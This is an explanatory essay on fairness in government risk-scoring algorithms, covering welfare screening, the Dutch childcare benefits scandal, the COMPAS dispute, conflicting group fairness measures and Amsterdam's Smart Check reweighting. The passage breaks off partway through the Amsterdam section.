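# Fairness in Government Algorithms and the Choice Between Majority Rule and Priority to the Worst-Off

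## How governments use algorithms to decide, and where fairness choices arise

Governments use algorithms to help decide which benefit claims to investigate, which tax returns to audit, and which families to offer help or housing. Most are statistical models that estimate something an official cannot yet know, such as whether a claim contains an error. Agencies use them largely because cases far outnumber staff. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses one model to score almost a million requests a year for advance benefit payments, according to documents that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and Computer Weekly described. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for further review.

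All such tools make mistakes, and the design of the tool and of the office that uses it determines who bears them. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness belongs to the whole decision system, meaning the data, score, cut-off, staff and appeals through which an agency decides a case, and that it makes little sense to ask whether an algorithm is fair on its own.

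### One application, step by step

Before a woman who has lost her job applies for income support, the agency has already made choices that affect her. It has chosen past claims, which investigators marked when they found them to be incorrect, as training data, the examples software uses to learn which features tend to go with an incorrect claim. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), a paper on algorithms and distributive justice, lists three common faults in such data: some groups are missing or misrepresented, some outcomes are mislabelled, and some records preserve past discrimination. If investigators spent years checking migrants more closely than everyone else, the files will contain more errors by migrants whether or not migrants made more. The agency also has to choose what the model should predict. A model built to predict any inaccuracy will flag more people who misread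 a form than one built to predict deliberate fraud.

The model then gives her claim a score for how likely it is to be incorrect. At this step, the agency chooses which facts about her the model may use. Many laws and policies restrict the use of characteristics such as sex, ethnicity or disability, and people who share one of these characteristics form a protected group. Dropping the characteristic from the data does not remove its influence, because a postcode can carry much of the same information as ethnicity.

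The next step is to apply a threshold, the score above which the agency acts. Her claim is either correct or incorrect, and her score is either above or below the threshold, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows invented numbers for 10,000 claims, of which 500 are incorrect.

| | Claim is incorrect | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above threshold: agency investigates** | True positive: 400 | False positive: 950 |
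| **Score below threshold: agency pays** | False negative: 100 | True negative: 8,550 |

This model catches four in five incorrect claims and wrongly flags one in ten correct ones. Yet 950 of its 1,350 investigations, about 70 percent, fall on people whose claims are correct. This is because of the low base rate, the share of a group that has the property the model is meant to predict. Only 5 percent of claims are incorrect, so a tenth of the correct claims outnumber the incorrect ones the model catches. If the base rate were 20 percent and the model's error rates stayed the same, only a third of the investigations would be false positives.

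Real systems can do worse. Amnesty International examined a Danish model that looks for benefit recipients who have moved abroad without reporting it, and found that 90 percent of the cases it opened involved no fraud, Fortune (2024) reported. That figure covers only the people the agency investigates, not the recipients the model rightly left alone. Where fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate model can produce a similar figure.

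Moving the threshold shifts harm from some people to others. Suppose the agency raises it, and the model now flags 300 of the incorrect claims and 380 of the correct ones. That spares 570 people an undeserved investigation and lets 100 more incorrect claims through. Whether this is better depends on how bad an investigation is and how much an overpayment costs, and accuracy statistics measure neither. Researchers can try to measure the values involved. Narayanan describes a survey on detention before trial in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does such grave harm that no existing risk tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it. A benefits agency could similarly ask how large an overpayment would have to be to justify leaving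 a household without income for a month.

The answer also depends on what an agency does after flagging an applicant. A false positive is a nuisance if the agency phones her to ask about a missing document, but it can make her miss her rent if the agency stops her payments the day her score crosses the threshold.

An official usually decides how to act on a score, and officials differ in how they do so. When Kentucky's courts introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants gained more from the change than black defendants did. According to research Narayanan cites, the scores were no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion had been, but judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail practice more than judges in mixed urban areas. An audit of the scores alone would not have shown this difference between judges.

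Finally, the applicant may appeal. An appeal corrects a false positive only if she learns what the agency holds against her and can afford to wait for the result. Someone has to decide who bears the burden of proof and whether payments continue in the meantime. Appeals need human staff, the expense that automation was supposed to cut, and Narayanan thinks this is why agencies resist appeals more than they resist adjusting a statistic.

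### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of formal childcare. The tax authority runs the scheme, which served about 583,000 households when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated it. In 2013 the tax authority adopted a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses government documents to reconstruct how it worked. The model scored applications for the risk of inaccuracy and changed its own rules as it processed more cases. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores.

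When the model selected a family, the tax authority suspended the benefit and opened an investigation. The official handling the file could not see which information had produced the score. A missing signature, or a late payment of the parent's share of the childcare bill, could lead to a demand for immediate payment of a large sum. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its cost, so it had a reason to keep claiming money back whether or not the accusations were true.

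Most victims of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the cabinet in 2021. The data protection authority imposed a €2.75 million fine for the unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, the Dutch technology magazine Computable reported.

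It would be a mistake to blame all of this on the model. Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The practice of reclaiming every cent over small mistakes was also older than the model: a parliamentary inquiry traced it over the years 2004 to 2019, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The government's own tests for recognising victims point the same way. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary responsible for redress listed five signs that the tax authority had treated a parent with bias:

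- It stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- It demanded too broad a set of documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It noticed that information was missing and did not ask for it.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Every item on that list concerns what officials did with a family's file. They could have done the same things using a model with equal error rates across groups.

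By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The minimum compensation is €30,000 and the average award about €40,400. The redress operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the same date, the state secretary told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Authorities also took more than 2,000 children from affected families into care, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

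The compensation scheme also made two kinds of error. A quick first test failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later accepted, roughly a third of all recognised victims. The newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 other parents had received compensation without good reason (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The state secretary called this account incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the surviving mail records prove only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent replied. Settling the number would require repeating every assessment, which she refused to put parents through. The old regime and the compensation scheme both involved a choice about who should bear the errors. The old regime accepted a great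 many false accusations to catch cheats, while the compensation scheme accepts some undeserved payments to avoid turning victims away again.

The right to go to court did not guarantee a prompt remedy either. Judges ordered the redress office 17,937 times to decide a case within a set period, and the office missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases.

### Who gets what, and who gets a say

This history repeatedly raises two questions that need separate answers: how errors and benefits should be distributed, and whose preferences should decide that.

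*From fair predictions to just decisions?* separates fairness in prediction from justice in distribution. Fairness requires that prediction errors not fall systematically on people with particular characteristics. Justice concerns the rule that turns predictions into decisions, which can be based on equality, desert, need or efficiency. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may have a just rule and still treat women unfairly, if its model underestimates how often women repay. The distinction is useful because it shows that a more accurate model cannot settle a dispute about who deserves help. But the paper also holds that the prediction step leaves little room for moral debate, which the Dutch case makes hard to accept. The tax authority's model predicted inaccuracy, which the authority treated as fraud, so the choice of what to predict was already a moral one.

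People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how gains and losses should be distributed. Some may want the largest total benefit across everyone, while others may want to give priority to whoever ends up worst off, even if that makes the total smaller.

The question of who has a say is about procedures, and three kinds matter here. A hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 10,000 of whom made the claims in the table, must choose between the lower and higher thresholds.

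Under majority rule, each person counts once and the option with the most support wins. The 90,000 people who claim nothing are numerous enough to decide the outcome on their own. The lower threshold may save them a little tax, and none of them will face an investigation.

A proportional procedure gives each group influence in proportion to its size, whether or not it is badly off. Claimants might hold a tenth of the seats on the board that sets the threshold, or get their way on about a tenth of such decisions.

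An egalitarian procedure gives priority or extra weight to the interests or voice of the worst-off. For example, claimants might hold half the seats regardless of how many they are, or they might be able to veto any change that makes them worse off.

None of these procedures guarantees a particular distribution. The majority might vote for the higher threshold out of sympathy, or because they could lose their own jobs next year. A board full of claimants might choose strict screening because fraud makes people distrust all claimants. An official who consulted nobody could impose the rule that is best for the worst-off. So the argument that claimants suffer most from errors is, to begin with, an argument about outcomes. To justify giving claimants extra votes, it needs another premise, such as that claimants know things about the system that others do not, or that people should have more control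 over decisions that affect them more.

### Why the state is a special case

Private companies also sort people by algorithm. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and journalists found that the chosen areas covered white residents at more than twice the rate of black residents. Despite this disparity, households outside those areas could still buy from other shops, whereas a parent whose benefit the tax authority stops cannot go to another authority. A careless company sometimes loses customers to competitors, but a tax authority has no competitors, so people have to rely on complaints, courts and elections to correct it.

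The people most often subject to these systems also have the least to fall back on. Benefit screening covers people who claim benefits, many of them because they are poor. Narayanan argues that automated hiring tests, which employers use mainly for low-paid jobs, concentrate harm among people on lower incomes, and that the standard definitions of fairness cannot capture this because each applies within a single system. A welfare model could likewise have identical error rates for men and women, or for citizens and migrants, and still make all its false accusations against people who needed help.

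In a democracy, people who will never apply for benefits help to set the rules for those who must. Narayanan insists that how much disparity to tolerate, and who gets to decide, are matters for democratic politics. He argues that a fairness rule the public dislikes will provoke fierce resistance however well philosophers defend it, and notes that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States. Some researchers and campaigners reply that changing public opinion takes too long, and that marginalised communities have waited long enough. Narayanan does not judge the morality of that reply, but he thinks it is bad strategy.

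His argument is strong as a prediction about which rules will last, but weaker as a case for giving the majority the final word over a system whose errors harm other people. Often, though, no vote takes place. A model needs an explicit goal before anyone can build it, and agencies that have not agreed on one may leave the choice to the engineers, who have no authority to make it. Narayanan gives the example of donor organ allocation, where the move to algorithms put the total benefit from transplants ahead of other moral considerations, apparently with little public awareness or debate.

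## Measures of group fairness and why they conflict

Engineers usually set a fairness target for a model by choosing a group fairness measure, a statistic they compute for each social group and then compare. Most of these statistics come from the four outcomes in the benefits example: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). N is the number of people in the group. A model meets a measure if the statistic is the same in every group. The last column gives each statistic for all 10,000 invented claims combined.

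| Measure | What must be equal across groups | What a claimant might ask | Benefits example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | (TP + FP) / N | Does the agency investigate people from my group as often as others? | 13.5% |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | If my claim is correct, does my group change my chance of an investigation? | 10% |
| Equalized odds | FP / (FP + TN) and TP / (TP + FN) | Whether my claim is correct or not, does my group change that chance? | 10% and 80% |
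| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | When the agency investigates people from my group, is it right as often as with others? | 30% |
| Calibration | Among people with score s, the fraction who have the property, which must equal s | Does a score of 0.3 mean a 30 percent risk for people like me? | Needs the individual scores |
| False positive share | FP / N | How likely is someone from my group to go through an investigation for nothing? | 9.5% |

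The true positive rate (TPR), TP / (TP + FN), is the fraction of incorrect claims that the model catches. The positive predictive value (PPV), TP / (TP + FP), is the fraction of investigations that find an incorrect claim. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser definition of calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in both groups, whether or not that risk equals the score. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s, group 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group 2), where S is the score and Y = 1 means that the person has the property.

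These statistics differ mostly in their denominators, and even specialists confuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as wrongly flagged people divided by all flagged people, which is actually 1 − PPV. In the benefits example, that mistake would turn a rate of 10 percent into 70 percent. The false positive share, which Amsterdam chose for its welfare model, is wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group, so it equals the false positive rate multiplied by the fraction of the group whose claims are correct. An agency can calculate the share more easily because it needs only its own investigations and a headcount. To calculate the false positive rate, it also needs to know how many of the claims it never checked were correct.

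Statistical parity is the only measure in the table that doesn't depend on whether predictions turned out to be right. Biased records of outcomes therefore don't affect it, but a model that made no mistakes would fail it wherever base rates differ between groups. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

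The main alternative to comparing groups is individual fairness, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. It requires a system to treat similar individuals similarly. Two people's chances of being investigated may differ by no more than the people do on a scale of similarity suited to the task. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel 2018) points out that the proposal does not settle how to construct this scale. Suppose two claimants have the same income and rent, but one speaks the language badly and makes mistakes on forms. Whether the agency may check her more often depends on whether her language ability counts as a relevant difference, and the agency has to answer that moral question before it can apply the definition.

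### The dispute over COMPAS

Much of the research on these measures grew out of a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, risk-scoring software that American courts use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Defendants answer questions about matters such as earlier arrests, work, housing and friends' criminal behaviour, but not about race. The software then scores their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10.

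The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, and the other figures below are calculated from them.

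| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High score, arrested again (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| High score, not arrested again (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, arrested again (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, not arrested again (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
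| False positive share | 22% | 14% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high risk score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have received a low risk score.

The vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), reanalysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued mainly that the scores met predictive parity, meaning that a high score was about equally likely to be right for black and white defendants. Chouldechova later tested both positions on ProPublica's data. She found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and met predictive parity at ProPublica's cut-off and at higher ones, but that error rates differed between the races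 across the whole range of cut-offs.

ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same 805 people by different totals. ProPublica divided them by the 1,795 black defendants who were not arrested again and got 45 percent. Northpointe's measure divides them by the 2,174 black defendants with high scores, which gives 37 percent, compared with 41 percent for white defendants. Both calculations are correct. The first matters to a defendant who intends to stay out of trouble and wants to know how the court will score him, and the second to a judge deciding how far to trust a high score. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn 2023) draws a similar distinction between people not wishing to be in the other group before the decision and not wishing it afterwards.

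*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's journalists had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in their dataset. Correcting the error does not vindicate either side. It lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and substantially changes the predictive values, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, which were the basis of ProPublica's complaint.

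A deeper weakness is that every measure in the first table except statistical parity relies on recorded outcomes being accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that American police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offences, especially minor ones such as drug use, so arrest records give a distorted picture of who commits crimes. The same problem arises when a benefits agency's files overstate migrants' mistakes.

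### Why the measures cannot all hold

No adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides, because the two groups had different base rates. Chouldechova proved this with a simple algebraic identity. The proof starts with a group of N people with base rate p.

1. N × p people have the property, and the model catches TP = TPR × N × p of them.
2. A fraction PPV of the people it flags have the property and the remaining 1 − PPV do not, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
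3. N × (1 − p) people lack the property, so FPR = FP / (N × (1 − p)).

Putting the first two lines into the third makes N cancel and leaves:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it applies to decisions by judges and caseworkers as well as software.

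Suppose an agency screens two groups of 1,000 people each. Fifty percent of group A and 20 percent of group B have the property. The model's PPV and TPR are 70 percent in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the property | 500 | 200 |
| True positives (70% of them) | 350 | 140 |
| People flagged (70% correctly) | 500 | 200 |
| False positives | 150 | 60 |
| People without the property | 500 | 800 |
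| **False positive rate** | **30%** | **7.5%** |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent member of group B. The agency could flag more people in group B until 30 percent of its innocent members were also under investigation. If the TPR stayed at 70 percent, group B would have 240 false positives and its PPV would fall to 37 percent. Members of group B could then object that most of the agency's suspicions about them were wrong. The agency could instead cut the false positive rate in group A to 7.5 percent while keeping the PPV at 70 percent. But it would then catch only 17.5 percent of the people in group A who have the property, compared with 70 percent in group B.

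The identity can also be used to estimate how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. If both groups had had the PPV and TPR of all defendants combined, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. This difference is roughly three-quarters of the gap ProPublica found. Much of the remainder arose because COMPAS flagged a larger fraction of black reoffenders (72 percent) than of white reoffenders (52 percent).

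Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the property get the same average score in each group.
- People who lack the property get the same average score in each group.

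For scores, the second and third conditions are the equivalents of equal false negative and false positive rates. The theorem states that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect, meaning the available data reveal for certain who has the property, or if the groups have equal base rates. Even with equal base rates, a model does not automatically meet the conditions. The easiest way to meet them is to give everyone the common base rate as their score, but this is useless for choosing whom to investigate.

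Requiring only near-equality does not avoid the problem. A second version of the theorem shows that if the conditions hold approximately, the data must come close to one of the same two exceptions.

### What the results leave open

An agency can still improve several measures at once. If better data raised the PPV and TPR in the example from 70 to 90 percent in both groups, the false positive rates would fall from 30 and 7.5 percent to 10 and 2.5 percent. Both groups would have fewer false positives and false negatives, and the gap between their false positive rates would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5. The ratio would remain four to one, however, because with equal PPV and TPR it depends only on the base rates. The agency could therefore truthfully report a large improvement even though innocent members of group A would still be four times as likely as those in group B to face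 an investigation.

Some pairs of measures are also more compatible than the phrase "impossibility theorem" suggests. Calibration concerns scores and error rates concern decisions, so the two can hold together. Patty and Penn cite a result by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar that, with good enough data on both groups, a designer can have calibrated scores and equal error rates. The designer must then give up predictive parity, by Chouldechova's identity. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration to a condition they call Spanning, which is compatible with equalized odds even in nontrivial cases.

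Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to drop. Others doubt that the conflict shows much about fairness. Ben Green and Lily Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called it "mistaking the map for the territory" to treat a conflict between statistics as proof that fairness is impossible.

### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are a poor guide to how a system treats people. In their view, a fair system holds everyone to the same standard, and whether it does so depends on what happens at the threshold. A false positive rate averages over everyone in the group who lacks the property, including people far from the threshold. Two groups with different distributions of risk will therefore generally have different error rates, even if the agency applies one threshold to both and estimates every individual's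 risk correctly. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

They illustrate the harm of ignoring it with data from Broward County, where the police rearrested 21 percent of black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes the right threshold a 25 percent risk. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is then to detain white defendants above 17 percent and black defendants above 31 percent. (The 2018 paper prints the two numbers the other way round, but its discussion only makes sense in this order.) A white defendant with a 20 percent risk would go to jail while a black defendant with a 30 percent risk went home. And if violent crime mostly hurts people in the offender's own community, black residents would suffer much of the extra crime that the more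 lenient threshold allows.

A false positive rate can also fall without anyone getting better treatment. The same researchers deliberately blurred the estimated risks for black defendants by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates of black and white defendants became equal once the scores for black defendants were barely better than guessing. In another of their examples, the police start arresting many more black people for minor drug offences. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so the courts release them. This adds more harmless people to the group and lowers the false positive rate for black defendants, so the harsher policy looks fairer by this measure.

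Diabetes screening is a clearer case because nobody attributes its errors to prejudice. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses American health survey data and assumes that a patient benefits from screening if the risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5 percent. Screening at that threshold misses 1.7 percent of white patients with diabetes but fewer than 0.1 percent of Asian patients with it. Thresholds of 0.9 percent for white patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7 percent. But then some white patients would take a test that does them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss one that would benefit them.

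This objection works very well for diabetes and less well for benefit fraud. The patient bears the burden of the test and gets the benefit, so moving away from the best threshold hurts the patient. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly assume that the burdens and benefits of detention stay mostly within a community. In a fraud investigation, the claimant bears the burden and the public treasury gets the money. A stricter threshold for one group can then leave that group worse off and everyone else better off, so unequal thresholds need not hurt both groups. The complaint that two people with equal risk get different treatment still applies.

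Even that complaint depends on the assumption that an error harms everyone equally. Robert Long, a philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that fairness means giving equal weight to the harm errors do to each group, and that thresholds should differ where the harm does. A month without benefits harms a household with no savings much more than one with savings. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in harm could justify different thresholds.

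The agency also partly shapes the distribution of risk, because it chooses which facts to collect. The philosopher David Gray Grant points out that people from disadvantaged groups often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable person in a poor neighbourhood may have no way to show that she is reliable. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without an unreasonable loss for others. On this view, an error gap is a reason to look for better information. But a gap does not reliably indicate that information is missing. In the Broward data, for example, the risk estimates separated violent reoffenders from others slightly better among black defendants than among white ones, even though black defendants had a much higher false positive rate.

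### Are the measures conditions of fairness?

The philosopher Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, criticizes the measures more generally. He imagines people who each receive a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It is hard to see how this could treat anyone unfairly because of their room, since the algorithm ignores the rooms and no better prediction is possible.

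Room A has 12 people whose coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 0.125 chance. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the results exactly match these chances, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But room A's coins are more predictable, so the rooms differ on several measures. The false positive rate is 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent, and the PPVs are 75 and 60 percent. Statistical parity also fails, because 12 people in room A are predicted to get heads and only 10 in room B. The false positive share, which is not on Hedden's list, is 15 percent in room A and 20 percent in room B.

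Hedden considers eleven measures and concludes that ten of them are not necessary conditions of fairness, although a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong. He thinks the eleventh, calibration within groups, probably is necessary, because without it the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups.

This argument is logically hard to fault, because one counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. The replies mostly question how much follows for real groups. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a paper in which she, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi argue that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Lazar and Stone add that past injustice can give people in this world reasons to care about unequal accuracy that would not apply in every conceivable world. Hedden himself admits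 that, unlike race, his rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how people behave.

Critics have also attacked his exemption for calibration. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups at once. A score can be calibrated by race but not by sex, and then it has no single meaning for one person. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel report that among defendants with a COMPAS score of 7, the police rearrested fewer than half of the women but more than 60 percent of the men. A black woman's score of 7 is roughly calibrated for her race but exaggerates the risk for her sex. Hu shows that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, since one can always define a group that consists of exactly the people the model gets wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that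 calibration is even necessary. He argues that nobody thinks a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring.

Calibration is not sufficient for fairness. A bank that wants to avoid black customers can score applicants by postcode alone and ignore their income and credit history. If black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated by race, and the bank can still turn away nearly all its creditworthy black applicants.

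A more modest position is to treat the measures as warning signs. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King hold that fairness requires equal care for each group, and they take a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that this care is missing. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants and about 0.76 among white defendants, so its errors more often overstated the risk for black defendants and understated it for white defendants. But the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who takes a similar view, warns that these ratios also shift with the base rate, so a difference between groups does not prove unequal care.

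Hedden limits his argument to predictions, and for a government agency this is the argument's most important limit. He allows that an agency may have to change how it acts on predictions, for example by using different thresholds for different groups. An agency can therefore accept everything he says about coins and still decide that its false accusations fall too heavily on one part of the population.

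### Trading fairness against performance

Recent work treats the choice more as a matter of degree than as a test to pass or fail. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) ask which decision rules lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other rule does better on fairness without doing worse on the decision maker's own goal, or the reverse. They consider every possible rule and a wide range of fairness measures, including some based on the worst-off group instead of equality. They find that the rules on the frontier apply a threshold, which may differ by group, to each person's estimated probability of having the property.

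Under some fairness measures, the best rule prefers people with lower chances of success. For example, a lender that must have the same repayment rate in two groups might lower the stronger group's rate by lending to its less reliable applicants. The rates would then be equal, but reliable applicants would have good reason to be angry. Wilms and Heitz also give an example in which a training method applies different thresholds to different groups even though it has no data on who belongs to which group.

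The frontier depends on the population, the goals and the chosen fairness measure, not on the software. That makes it useful in discrimination disputes, where a court may want to know whether the decision maker could have reached its goal with less inequality. If an agency's system falls short of the frontier, a fairer one exists that performs just as well. A system already on the frontier can be made fairer only by reducing its performance.

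*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney, 2025) addresses how much performance to give up. Kinney adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi on combining different people's preferences, replacing the people with measures of fairness and accuracy. He concludes that someone who cares about several measures should convert each into a utility and take a weighted sum. The conversion need not be proportional, so a person might care a great deal about reducing a large gap in error rates and very little about closing the last percentage point.

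Harsanyi's theorem shows that, under its premises, utilities should be combined as a weighted sum, but choosing the weights is still a value judgement. Using a weighted sum is not quite neutral either, because if the utilities change smoothly, a given gain in accuracy will always outweigh a small enough loss of fairness. Anyone who thinks that no gain in accuracy can justify even a small loss of fairness has to reject one of the theorem's premises.

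## Attempts to correct unfair screening in Amsterdam and at the US tax agency

Amsterdam and the US tax agency both screened some groups more heavily than others, even though neither used race or nationality to score anyone. Amsterdam tried to correct this by changing its model's training data. In the American case, researchers tested changing what the model predicts.

### How Smart Check worked

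Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every application and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) cites figures from a city adviser showing that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted the model to flag fewer people and be right more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

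Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model from the city and tested it. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. If an application scored above 0.56, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry.

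The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that these labels depended partly on subjective judgement. The files were also unrepresentative, because they covered only people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. More than half were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

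Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged / all flagged) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged / everyone) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged / all who did not merit investigation) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

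The false discovery rate is 1 minus the positive predictive value, and it is the only measure here on which Dutch applicants did worse. Which group did worse depends on the measure because the base rates differ. The last two rows imply that 47.0 percent of the Dutch applications and 59.7 percent of the non-Dutch ones merited investigation.

The gap was larger between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then checked its caseworkers for bias too, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers' errors more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

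This is odd, since the model had learned from the caseworkers' own files. Caseworkers may have sent non-Dutch applicants to investigators only when something looked clearly wrong. The non-Dutch files would then contain more errors than non-Dutch applications in general, and the model would learn to suspect features that non-Dutch applicants have in common. The published totals fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

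### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided to spread the harm of undeserved investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure reflected the efficiency of the predictions rather than their impact on vulnerable people.

That is a reasonable argument against the false discovery rate, but it doesn't settle the choice between the other measures. Suppose the city had equalized the burden on the two groups by lowering the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70 percent, while the base rates stayed the same. The model would still have flagged 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing to merit investigation, compared with 26 percent of such Dutch applicants.

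### How reweighting worked

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. It increased the weight of Western applicants who had merited investigation and of non-Western applicants who had not. It reduced the weight of the other two groups.

For example, suppose the training data contain 100 files from each group, and 40 Western files and 60 non-Western files have the label.

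| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Merited investigation | 40 files × 1.25 = 50 | 60 files × 0.83 = 50 |
| Did not merit investigation | 60 files × 0.83 = 50 | 40 files × 1.25 = 50 |

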